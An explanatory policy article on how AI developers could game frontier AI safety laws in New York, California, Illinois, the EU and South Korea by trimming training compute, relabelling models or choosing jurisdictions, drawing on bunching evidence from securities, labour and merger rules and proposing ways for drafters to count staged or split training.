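# Gaming of AI regulation by developers: thresholds, definitions and choice of jurisdiction

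## The rules at issue and what gaming them means

Several governments now have laws aimed at the developers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Lawmakers fear that such models could help someone make a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack without human supervision, or escape their developers' control. The laws don't cover most developers, because they apply only to those who pass a numerical threshold, whose product fits a definition and who have some link to the territory. Gaming such a law means arranging one's affairs so that it does not apply, or applies less, while the risk it targets remains. Tax authorities have dealt with this behaviour for decades, but in AI it is still mostly a prediction.

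A hypothetical company plans to train a general-purpose model using 1.1 × 10^26 arithmetic operations. It had revenue of $700 million last year, and it trains and sells in New York. From January 1, 2027, the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Under the amended text (New York State Senate, 2026), the company would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, summarise its risk assessments whenever it releases a new model, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The company could comply, or it could shorten the training run, describe the product differently, or move the work out of the state.

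### The vocabulary, applied to the case

If the company trains the model as planned and publishes what the Act requires, it complies.

Suppose that it stops the run at 0.99 × 10^26 operations instead. This is avoidance, because the company stays within the letter of the law and hides nothing. Whether it is also gaming depends on what happens to the risk. The computation used in large training runs has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024). At that rate, cutting the run from 1.1 to 0.99 × 10^26 operations undoes roughly four weeks of growth. The smaller model could probably do nearly everything the larger one could, so the risk remains even though the duties no longer apply. Cutting the run to a tenth would be different, because the model would be much weaker and the law would have reduced the risk by deterrence.

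Evasion breaks the law, usually by concealment or false reporting. For example, a company might train a model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations but report 0.9 × 10^26 to stay under a threshold of 10^26. Better definitions do little to prevent false reporting, which audits and penalties address more effectively.

Avoision, a blend of "avoidance" and "evasion", is conduct on the border between the two that complies with the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) applies the idea to the European Union's AI Act and uses three criteria: the conduct complies with the letter of the law, it runs contrary to the law's intent, and it makes economic sense for the firm. The RAISE Act covers only a "foundation model", meaning one trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks.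 A company might train a model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations, sell it as a specialised programming tool, and argue that it was not designed for generality, even though customers can use it for many other tasks. A court might accept or reject that argument.

Those criteria could catch the shortened run as well, so the boundary with ordinary avoidance is not sharp. It helps a drafter to ask whether the facts have changed or only their description. Shortening the run does bring the model below the legislature's threshold, while relabelling a model leaves it as large and as general as before.

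Regulatory arbitrage exploits a difference in the legal treatment of the same activity. The difference may be between categories within one law. New York, for example, places heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the company could try to avoid them by placing the model in a small subsidiary with hardly any sales. This would fail because the Act adds in the revenue of affiliates, which are companies under common control. The difference may also be between places. Arbitrage then often takes the form of jurisdiction shopping, which means choosing where to incorporate, train or sell because of the rules there. Our company might move its training to a state without such a law and keep selling to New Yorkers. This would work if the Act covered only models trained in New York, but it covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in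 the state.

### Efficiency gains and withdrawal from a market

A developer can stay below a threshold without gaming it. Suppose the company's researchers find a better training method and reach the planned capability with 0.7 × 10^26 operations. The model then falls outside the Act, though it poses the same risk as if it had been trained with the old method. Heim and Koessler treat such gains as the gradual progress of the field rather than circumvention, which seems right because the company would have adopted the method even if no law existed. This case differs from gaming in the company's motive, which a regulator can rarely observe.

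The remedy also differs, since an efficiency gain calls for a new numerical threshold and gaming for more precise wording. California's SB 53 provides for revising the threshold. Under the enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the state's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of the models and developers covered.

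Leaving a market is also not gaming, at least in the simple case. If a company stops offering a service in a state and people there no longer use it, the company has escaped the rule by ending the activity it regulates. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, warned in December 2026 that inconsistent state requirements could lead some services to withdraw. This forecast comes from an interested party, but it is reasonable for small firms.

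A developer that leaves New York but sells the same model everywhere else escapes the state's authority over the model but removes only part of the state's exposure to catastrophic risk from it. The American state laws define that risk as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, and the causes they list include weapons and cyberattacks, which cross borders.

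### Why lawmakers count computation

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting a very large set of numbers, its parameters, as the model processes data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, not the speed at which they are performed. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations would take about 10,000 of these chips a year. Real runs need more chips or more time because chips do not sustain their rated speed.

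Lawmakers use training compute as a stand-in for a model's danger, because nobody can measure the danger before the model exists. A developer can estimate compute before training starts and calculate it before release, and an outside party, such as the cloud company that rents out the chips, can check the figure without seeing trade secrets. Compute also correlates with capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and the size of its errors, and models with smaller errors tend to be able to do more. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold also spares small firms.

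Heim and Koessler add that compute is hard to game, because a developer who uses less of it will generally get a weaker and so less risky model. This argument is sound for large cuts in compute but weak near the threshold, as the four weeks in the example show. It also depends on agreement about which operations count. The state laws count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together with the original training run, whereas Heim and Koessler would count only the original run.

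In a 2024 paper, Sara Hooker doubted that compute tracks risk well enough and warned that thresholds could soon be obsolete. Some defenders of compute thresholds dispute her paper but concede that compute is only a crude proxy for risk. Some models above a threshold will be harmless, some below it will be dangerous, and efficiency gains weaken the link between compute and risk every year. These defenders propose using the threshold as a first filter to select models for scrutiny, then testing those models to decide what the developer must do.

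The first prominent rule of this kind in the United States was President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. It required developers to notify the government of training above 10^26 operations, share safety test results and report how they protected the finished model from theft. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the 10^26 figure now appears in three state laws.

### The laws in December 2026

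| Law | Number | Regulated person | Territorial link | Date of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP, above which the Act presumes "systemic risk" | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | Placing the model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based | In force August 1, 2024; duties for general-purpose models from August 2, 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in annual revenue, affiliates included | "Frontier developer"; "large frontier developer" above the revenue line | None stated in the definitions or main duties | January 1, 2026 |
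| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same as California | Same as California | Model developed, deployed or operating in whole or in part in the state | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California | For the duty to file a disclosure statement: developing, deploying or operating a model in whole or in part in the state | January 1, 2027; safety framework and yearly audit from January 1, 2028 |
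| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP, set by presidential decree | AI business operator | Conduct in Korea, or conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users | January 22, 2026 |

The European and Korean rows need the most care because the European Commission can amend its figure without new legislation and the Korean government can amend its decree. A drafter who wants to copy either should read the version in force at the time.

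The three American rows are close to identical by design. New York's governor signed amendments on March 27, 2026 that brought the RAISE Act into line with SB 53, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois followed on July 6 with a statute that Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as modelled in significant part on the other two. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three together as a de facto national standard.

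A developer therefore gains little by choosing one of these states over another to escape coverage. The states' requirements for covered developers still differ. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. Only Illinois requires a yearly independent audit, under its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

The compute and revenue thresholds in the state laws trigger different duties. Every developer above 10^26 operations must publish basic facts about a new model and report critical safety incidents. Only those also above the revenue threshold must write and follow a safety framework. In New York, the attorney general can seek civil penalties only from these higher-revenue developers, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with revenue near $500 million may care more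 about the revenue threshold than the compute threshold.

California's SB 53 does not specify a territorial link. This matters to drafters because the law's reach then depends on general principles about how far a state may regulate business done elsewhere, and a developer can dispute whether the law applies to it. New York's legislature copied most of SB 53 but added a section on scope.

Federal law has not changed the table's American rows. The Trump administration has sought pre-emption, by which a valid federal law overrides state law, since at least December 11, 2025, when Executive Order 14365 directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws. The White House released a legislative framework in March 2026, and the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed policy statement in July. None of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group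 EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out. The Justice Department has since moved the task force's work into a new Super Intelligence Task Force, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

States can back down under pressure without being overruled. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act, which worked differently from the laws in the table, before any court had ruled on the suits that the Justice Department and the AI company xAI brought against it.

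Congress could still weaken the state laws in the table. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. As introduced, it would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, which make up most of the three state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two authors, proposed in November to let stricter state laws survive. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes by December 1, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The original wording could leave the state laws with little force, depending on how courts read "new", while Trahan's version would probably preserve them.

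### Three tests, and little evidence yet

Each law in the table uses three tests to determine whether it applies: a threshold, measured in operations and sometimes also in dollars; a definition, such as "foundation model" or "general-purpose AI model"; and a territorial link, which California's law does not state. A developer that fails any one test is outside the law, so perfecting the threshold achieves little if the drafter neglects the definition. The invented company could shorten its training run to stay under the threshold, relabel its model to avoid the definition, or move to avoid the territorial link.

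Few cases of developers doing any of this have been documented, because the laws are new. California's law has been in effect for eleven months, and those of New York and Illinois have not yet started. Yew and colleagues found little documentation of avoision under the EU Act in mid-2025, before its duties for general-purpose models had begun, and supported their predictions largely with older episodes from other fields. For instance, when the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers turned to radiation and mutagenic chemicals, which gave them similar plants outside the legal definition. AI developers may well treat definitions they dislike in the same way, but this is evidence by analogy.

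## Estimating whether a developer gains by staying outside a rule

Whether AI developers will behave like the seed producers depends largely on money. A developer gains by staying outside a rule when avoiding it would harm the business less than being covered would. Avoiding the rule can mean a weaker model, lost sales, a damaged reputation and the risk that a court rejects the arrangement. Being covered means paying staff and auditors, releasing models later, disclosing information the developer would rather keep private, and risking fines or lawsuits. A drafter should estimate both sides for a firm just above the proposed threshold, because that firm would need to change the least to get below it.

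Economists have a formula for this comparison. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, studied American listed companies, whose duties depend partly on their public float, the market value of the shares that outsiders hold. In their model, a company would choose a float of z if there were no rule. It actually chooses e, and a rule costing k applies once e reaches a threshold T. The company picks the e that minimises

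Φ(e − z) + k, where k counts only if e ≥ T.

Φ is the cost to a company of departing from its preferred float. For a given company, it rises with the square of the proportional cut, so a 20% cut costs four times as much as a 10% cut. The cost of the rule, k, is the same however far the company is above the threshold, T. Companies just above T therefore reduce their float to avoid the rule, those far above it pay k, and a marginal company in between is indifferent between the two.

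The same reasoning should apply to training runs, at least for small cuts. A developer that plans well keeps adding compute until the last addition brings in about as much as it costs, so leaving it out reduces profit very little. The rate at which the loss grows with larger cuts is much less certain.

### Why thresholds invite bunching

American health insurance law contains a notch, a point at which a small increase in size brings a sudden jump in cost. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) reports that some firms with more than 50 full-time employees and no health plan owe $2,000 for each employee beyond the first 30. Hiring a 51st full-time employee therefore raises such a firm's penalty from zero to $42,000.

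An income tax with rising rates avoids this problem, because the higher rate applies only to income above the line and nobody loses by earning one more dollar. The compute thresholds in the AI laws are notches, since all the duties attached to a threshold arrive together. (The global minimum tax also has a size threshold.)

If firms respond to a notch, they bunch just below it and leave a gap just above. Economists measure the excess of firms below the notch by comparing the actual distribution with the smooth one they would expect without the rule. A large excess suggests that many firms found it cheaper to move below the notch than to comply.

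### A worked example

Suppose the hypothetical company's planned run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations costs $500 million and the finished product earns $10 million a day. All figures in this example are invented. If the law only requires the company to publish documents and report incidents, compliance might cost $5 million, or 1% of the cost of the run.

Stopping at 0.99 × 10^26 operations would save a tenth of the run's cost, or $50 million. Suppose that the weaker model earns 2% less in its first year, a loss of $73 million, and that legal advice and damage to the company's reputation cost another $10 million. Staying outside the rule then costs the company a net $33 million, so it complies.

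Now add a duty to wait 30 days before release. At $10 million a day, the wait costs $300 million.

| | Publishing and reporting only | With a 30-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of coverage | $5 million | $305 million |
| Cost of staying outside | $33 million | $33 million |
| Cheaper choice | Comply, by $28 million | Shorten the run, by $272 million |

A three-day wait would be enough to change the company's decision. The calculation assumes that the company loses the delayed sales for good and cannot do the required work during training. If it recovered half of the sales later, the 30-day wait would still cost $150 million.

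A 2% chance that a published risk assessment leads to a $2 billion judgment adds an expected liability cost of $40 million, which is also enough to make the shorter run cheaper. The cost of disclosure is harder to estimate because it depends on what competitors learn.

The three American state laws mainly require developers to publish, to report and, in Illinois, to undergo an audit. None of these duties makes a developer wait for permission to release a model, so the motive to avoid them should be weak. A law that required official approval before release would create a much stronger motive.

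Securities regulation offers a rare comparison of light and heavy duties at the same threshold. From 2007, American companies with a public float below $700 million had 15 extra days to file their reports, and Ewens and colleagues found no bunching below that line before 2012. Bunching appeared after the JOBS Act gave newly listed companies below the line the larger benefits of lighter disclosure and an exemption from the outside audit of their internal controls.

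### Published estimates of compliance costs

Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance with the EU AI Act could cost as much as €400,000, or add as much as 17% to development costs, but they don't tie either figure to a particular kind of system. They present the two figures as equivalent, which would imply a project costing about €2.4 million, roughly one two-hundredth of the cost of the invented training run. For that run, 17% would be $85 million, while €400,000 would be less than 0.1% of the cost, so a drafter should use neither figure for a frontier model.

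The other estimates below concern ordinary companies. They help with method, but they say little about what an AI law would cost.

| Estimate | What it concerns | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Up to €400,000, or 17% of development costs | EU AI Act; kind of system unspecified | Earlier estimates cited by Yew and colleagues |
| Median of $125,000 at the start and $90,000 a year | Faster financial reporting by US companies with a float near $75 million | Companies' own forecasts, cited by Ewens and colleagues |
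| Median of $580,000 | Rules on internal financial controls for smaller US listed companies | Official survey, cited by Ewens and colleagues |
| 4.1% of market value, as a present value | Disclosure and control rules for the median US listed company | Inferred from bunching by Ewens and colleagues |
| Equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour | French duties that begin at 50 employees | Inferred from firm sizes by Garicano and colleagues |

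Companies' own forecasts of compliance costs need particular caution. In the survey on faster reporting, companies of similar size estimated starting costs of anywhere from $12,500 to $5 million, and Ewens and colleagues suspect a large upward bias. Economists can avoid that bias by inferring a rule's cost from how firms rearrange themselves to stay outside it, but the result then depends on their model of what the rearrangement cost.

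### Bunching outside AI

The evidence on bunching comes from fields with many more firms. Ewens and colleagues treat a few thousand listed companies as a small sample for estimating bunching, and far fewer developers train models near 10^26 operations.

#### French firms at 50 employees

A French firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council, a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan, among other duties. Garicano and colleagues examined firms' tax returns from 1995 to 2007 and found a spike in the number of firms with 49 employees, followed by a sharp drop at 50. They concluded that some productive firms were staying small to avoid the duties. In their main estimate, the marginal firm was indifferent between 49 employees and about 59. The duties cost a firm with exactly 50 employees only about a fifth of one worker's annual wage.

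Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, counted employees again using payroll records. Employers can't easily manipulate these records, and errors in them bring heavy fines. Using the same definition of the workforce as the tax form, they found no spike, but the share of firms that under-reported rose from about 50% to 70% at the threshold. Firms with 50 employees were especially likely to leave out one, firms with 51 to leave out two, and so on.

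The firms risked little by giving a false headcount on the tax form, because it brought no tax penalty. But the declared headcount was usually the only public figure for a firm's size, so unions were likely to use it. The share of firms with a works council jumped from about 25% to 60% when the declared headcount, not the real one, passed 49.

Garicano and colleagues knew that the spike was weaker in payroll data. They argue that their cost estimate depends mainly on the lower number of firms at all sizes above the threshold, not on the spike itself. Part of the estimate may therefore hold. But Askenazy and colleagues have better evidence on the spike, because they kept the definition constant and changed only the source of the count.

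Garicano and colleagues also found unusually high productivity just below 50 employees, which they took as a sign that good firms were limiting their growth. Underreporting headcount could produce the same pattern, because it makes output per worker look higher. Most of the French spike therefore looks like misreporting rather than real restructuring.

#### American companies below public-float limits

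Ewens and colleagues found firms bunching below three limits on public float, at $25 million, $75 million and $700 million. The bunching appeared only in the years when each limit mattered, and they found none at other round figures where no rule applied.

They then compared companies just below each limit with companies just above it, in years with and without the rule. Those below had more debt, paid out more to shareholders, and were more likely to release bad news in the quarter when regulators measure the float. Their investment, total assets and insider ownership did not differ significantly. These companies had really changed their finances, but the businesses were as large as before. This is close to gaming as defined here, because the measured quantity moved while much of what the rule was meant to oversee stayed the same.

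*Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach* reports a relatively small excess of companies at the $75 million limit, concentrated in 2003–2009 and almost absent in 2010–2015. The two studies largely agree on whether bunching occurred, since Ewens and colleagues used only 2003–2007 for that limit, but they disagree about how large a burden it implies. Ewens and colleagues estimate that compliance costs fell after the first few years of the rules, which may be why the bunching faded.

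#### Mergers below the notification threshold

American law requires companies to notify the competition authorities of mergers above a certain value and to wait 10 to 30 days before completing them. In 2020, the authorities investigated about 8.4% of reported deals that were above the threshold by no more than $50 million, according to *Stealth Mergers* (2024). For merging competitors, the chance of an investigation, and of losing the deal, probably matters more than the wait.

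*Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (Kepler, Naiker and Stewart, 2020) found about 40% more deals than expected just below the threshold. These deals tended to include terms that allowed the parties to assign a lower price, such as payments that depend on later results or jobs for the target's managers after the sale. They fall somewhere between restructuring and misreporting, because the contracts are real but the merger still goes ahead and affects competition.

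*Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) studied the effects of raising the merger notification threshold in 2001, from $10 million to $50 million in the American Economic Association's simplified account. Notifications fell by 70% and investigations by 90%, according to Wollmann's *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* (2023). Mergers between competitors rose sharply among the newly exempt deals, but not among those that still required notification. The newly exempt companies didn't need to rearrange anything, so the rise is evidence of lost deterrence rather than gaming, and is relevant to the harm from setting a threshold too high.

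The later paper also reports a measurement problem. After 2001, the number of deals with undisclosed values rose by nearly 50% relative to deals with published values. Lawyers had warned clients that announcing an exempt merger could draw the authorities' attention to it. AI developers below a compute threshold might likewise stop publishing their compute figures, though this is a prediction.

### Do large developers have a reason to game?

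Sceptics doubt that frontier developers would shrink a training run to stay outside a rule. A company spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a run to get the most capable model it can, so it would be odd to weaken that model to save $5 million. The leading developers may also be too far above the threshold. A developer planning a run of 10^27 operations would have to cut it by 90% to reach 10^26. If losses followed the squared curve in the economic model of Ewens and colleagues, this cut would lose the developer 81 times as much as a 10% cut, before allowing for the larger business at stake.

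Lying looks no more attractive. Transformer's autumn 2024 article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* says it is hard to imagine a company that would spend hundreds of millions on a model and then "brazenly lie to the government about it" when it had a good chance of being caught. Training at this scale involves chip suppliers, investors and many employees, any of whom might contradict a false report. The French firms faced no comparable risk, since hardly anyone checked the headcounts on their tax forms.

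Being covered by a rule can benefit a developer. Ewens and colleagues note that some companies may comply voluntarily because it sends a good signal to investors. Publishing a safety framework may likewise help an AI developer win contracts with banks or governments.

The sceptics are probably right about the largest developers under the present state laws, though their argument about lying depends on detection and reputation, because New York's maximum fines of $1 million and $3 million are small for such companies. Fines under the EU Act are larger and can reach €35 million or 7% of global revenue. Yew and colleagues point out that these fines give firms a reason to keep to the letter of the law while looking for ways around it to avoid the cost of compliance.

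A developer is more likely to gain by staying outside a rule if it is near the threshold, and which firms are near it changes from year to year. If a developer's compute grows fourfold a year, a firm that used 0.3 × 10^26 operations last year will use 1.2 × 10^26 this year, and could stay under a 10^26 threshold with a modest cut in compute. Compliance is also a greater burden for smaller firms, because much of the cost is fixed. A hypothetical $5 million compliance bill is 1% of the cost of a $500 million training run but 10% of the cost of a $50 million one.

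Many of these firms will be fast followers, which try to match the leaders' capabilities some months later and at lower cost. A follower that competes on price loses less from a slightly weaker model, and it may be able to recover the lost capability in other ways. The AI developer Cohere lists several in its policy paper *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), including better training data and training on the outputs of stronger models. The paper notes that the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 outperformed the much larger Falcon 180B, though Falcon was older, so much of the difference reflects general progress in the field. Cohere also warned that compute thresholds could give developers an incentive to game them. This too is a prediction, and Cohere has a commercial interest in where thresholds are set.

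The prospect of heavier duties could also change the calculation for the leaders. Legislators and regulators tend to reuse existing thresholds. In 2002 the $75 million float limit was used to set filing deadlines and to postpone the new rules on internal controls for smaller companies. By 2008 it also determined how much companies had to disclose. Three state laws and a federal bill have likewise adopted the figure of 10^26 operations from a now-revoked executive order. A developer deciding whether to cross that threshold will consider the duties that may come later as well as those in force today.

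Some proposals under discussion would cost developers far more than publishing a safety framework. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, describe a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders that would impose a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in stock. They warn that badly designed AI taxes could encourage gaming, and that taxes on electricity or water could lead companies to shop for jurisdictions and move computation abroad. The expense of relocating reduces what a developer gains by avoiding a rule, as does settling for a weaker model.

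A drafter can't know what later legislators will add, but can avoid attaching an expensive duty to a single compute threshold. Suppose the wait before release started at zero for a run of 10^26 operations and lengthened steadily to 30 days at 3 × 10^26. The hypothetical company would then wait a day and a half. Coverage would cost it $20 million in all, compared with $33 million for staying outside, so it would comply. This graduated rule would still give developers some reason to trim their runs, and regulators would need more precise compute figures to apply it.

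## Counting training compute so that split or staged training is covered

Nobody can give a precise compute figure for a model until the law settles which operations count toward its total. Developers rarely train a model in a single run. They begin with pre-training, a long run on a very large dataset that gives the model its general abilities. They then adjust it by fine-tuning, which uses a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset, and by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Some start from the weights of an older model (the trained values of its parameters) or use a large model to teach a smaller one. If the law counts each step separately, a developer can use far more than 10^26 operations to build a model without any step crossing a 10^26 threshold.

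In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) identified four techniques that could keep a capable model below a threshold: heavy fine-tuning, using an earlier model to teach a new one, enlarging an existing model, and using more compute when the model answers. The paper describes what developers could do and doesn't report that any developer has done it. Pistillo and Villalobos wrote at the end of 2024 about Executive Order 14110, California's vetoed SB 1047 and the EU AI Act. The order has since been revoked, and the EU and California have closed some of the gaps.

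### Separate runs on the same weights

Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and three months later trains the same weights with another 2.5 × 10^24. Neither run reaches the EU's threshold of 10^25, but together they total 1.05 × 10^25.

The EU adds up the compute used across stages of training. The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret that word broadly. Once the large pre-training run begins, all later work on the model by the provider, or by others on its behalf, counts as part of the same model. A provider that expects to stay below the threshold must keep monitoring its total and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross it. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers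 of general-purpose models up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The guidelines cover training both before and after release, but the Act's explanatory recital mentions only activities "prior to deployment". A company that released its model after the first training run could therefore argue that the second run doesn't count. The guidelines are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice would make the final decision. Drafters in other jurisdictions can avoid this dispute by writing "before or after release" into the statute.

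California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26. If a developer trains a model with 7 × 10^25 and later adds 4 × 10^25, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 crosses the threshold only if the later training counts. It counts under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" by the developer. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reads the provision the same way. The vetoed SB 1047 would not have covered this model, because it counted fine-tuning only if the starting model was already above 10^26.

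The Commission has taken a similar approach to finished products. In its draft guidelines on high-risk AI systems, it assesses split architectures as a whole to prevent circumvention, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*.

A drafter who borrows from the EU should check which version of the text they are using. The Commission's text on general-purpose models is dated July 18, 2025, but Mayer Brown (2026) lists guidelines on the same subject published on July 18, 2026. The later date is probably an error, but it could refer to a revision. The amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026 did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

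### What goes into the total

The Commission's general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. It gives examples of what does and doesn't count, and may revise them.

| Compute spent on | Counts towards the EU total? |
|---|---|
| Any training that directly updates the model's parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not public, including samples thrown away | Yes |
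| Training older weights that the provider merges into the model or starts from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the larger model that teaches a smaller one | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning | No |
| Failed experiments and exploratory research | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |

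The Commission excludes the compute used to generate public synthetic data because providers may be unable to tell such data from other public data. This makes sense for data published by others, but a developer that generates data and then publishes it could apparently leave that compute out of its total. A drafter could limit the exclusion to data that came from someone other than the developer and its affiliates.

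Providers may estimate the total in either of two ways. They can multiply the number of chips by the seconds they run, their rated speed and the share of that speed they achieve. For example, 6,000 of the A100 chips described earlier, working at half their rated speed for 99 days, perform about 8 × 10^24 operations. Alternatively, they can multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (the fragments into which software divides text) and then by six, a method that suits most large language models. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 13.3 trillion tokens also takes about 8 × 10^24 operations.

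The Commission accepts an error of up to 30% of the reported figure, provided that the estimate is the provider's best judgement. A company could report 8.1 × 10^24 in good faith when the true total was 1.05 × 10^25. That allowance is about as large as the second run in the example. The Commission allows it because providers must estimate before training starts, but a drafter could require notification when the top of the estimated range, rather than the middle, reaches the threshold. With a 30% margin, a provider would then have to notify once its estimate reached about 7.7 × 10^24.

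### When a second company continues the training

The outcome in the EU example changes if a different company carries out the second run on its own behalf. The Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of the result only if the modification changes the model significantly. Its indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original training compute. The second run's 2.5 × 10^24 operations are 31% of the original 8 × 10^24, so the second company falls below that threshold, while the first company's total remains at 8 × 10^24. The finished model took 1.05 × 10^25 operations to train, but neither company has the duties for systemic risk unless the Commission designates the model individually.

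If the second company had used 2.7 × 10^24, or 34%, it would have become the provider. Its total would then apparently have been 1.07 × 10^25, because the Commission includes the compute used to train any weights that a provider starts from.

The Commission uses a fraction instead of a fixed number because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. It admits that few modifications would meet this threshold today. Companies that don't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it use a fallback threshold. If the original model is not classed as posing systemic risk, the fallback is a third of 10^23, the level at which the Commission generally begins to regard a model as general-purpose. The second run in the example is about 75 times the fallback threshold, so the second company would become a provider if the first kept its compute figure secret, but not if it published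 the figure.

California's SB 53 raises a different problem because it defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute on a model to pass the threshold of 10^26 operations. If one company trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and another adds 4 × 10^25, the model's total passes the threshold, but neither company has used that much itself. A court might still attribute the first company's run to the second, because the Act includes that run in the model's total, but the wording leaves room for dispute.

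The doubt remains even if the two companies are subsidiaries of the same parent. SB 53 combines affiliates' revenue, but its definitions do not do the same for compute. A drafter could close this gap by counting compute used by the developer, its affiliates and anyone working on their behalf. Independent firms that make small changes to a published model would still be outside the rule, which is probably what the legislature wanted.

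### How much fine-tuning to count

Heim and Koessler gave three reasons for leaving later training out of the count. The scaling laws that link compute to performance describe pre-training. Fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much compute as pre-training. The highest figure they knew of, apart from one small robotics model, was about 14%. Because many firms fine-tune the same model, measuring compute each time would be impractical.

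The last reason applies mainly to fine-tuning by others, since a developer can keep records of its own. The second reason dates from 2024 and weakens as developers use more compute for reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler also report that changes made after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. This suggests that compute measures such improvements poorly, but it is little reason for a law to ignore them.

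As a compromise, Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning compute once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, whether in one run or in several added together. They regard fine-tuning below that level as ordinary adjustment and anything above it as possible retraining in disguise.

They derive the number from a 2022 scaling study known as Chinchilla, which measured a model's errors by its "loss". In the Chinchilla data, loss varied by about 1% from chance alone, so Pistillo and Villalobos took a 2% fall as the smallest reliable sign of improvement. They assumed that loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. The compute needed to bring loss down to 98% of its earlier level is then

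0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the original.

That is an increase of 14.4%, which they rounded up to 15%.

The calculation is sound, but it applies a relationship found in pre-training to fine-tuning, which uses different data and has different effects. It also finds the smallest improvement a researcher could detect, which may have little to do with danger. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite an exception, a training method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute.

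A 15% allowance would also create a small gap. A developer could train a model with 9.9 × 10^25 operations, add 1.4 × 10^25 of fine-tuning and stay below a 10^26 threshold, even though the total was 1.13 × 10^26. California's current rule avoids this gap by counting all of the developer's later training. That is better for a developer's own models, while an allowance of 15% or a third makes more sense for deciding when an outside firm should take on duties.

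One drawback of counting all training compute is that the total never falls. A model that began at 6 × 10^25 and received updates of 10^25 each year would cross the threshold with the fifth update, even if the updates only kept its knowledge current. This matters little while covered developers only have to publish documents, but it would matter more if they had to stop and wait for approval once a model crossed the threshold.

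### Distillation from a larger model

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student can acquire much of the teacher's ability without repeating the teacher's training. Pistillo and Villalobos discuss distillation alongside two related reinforcement learning techniques, kickstarting and reincarnation, in which a new model also learns from an earlier one.

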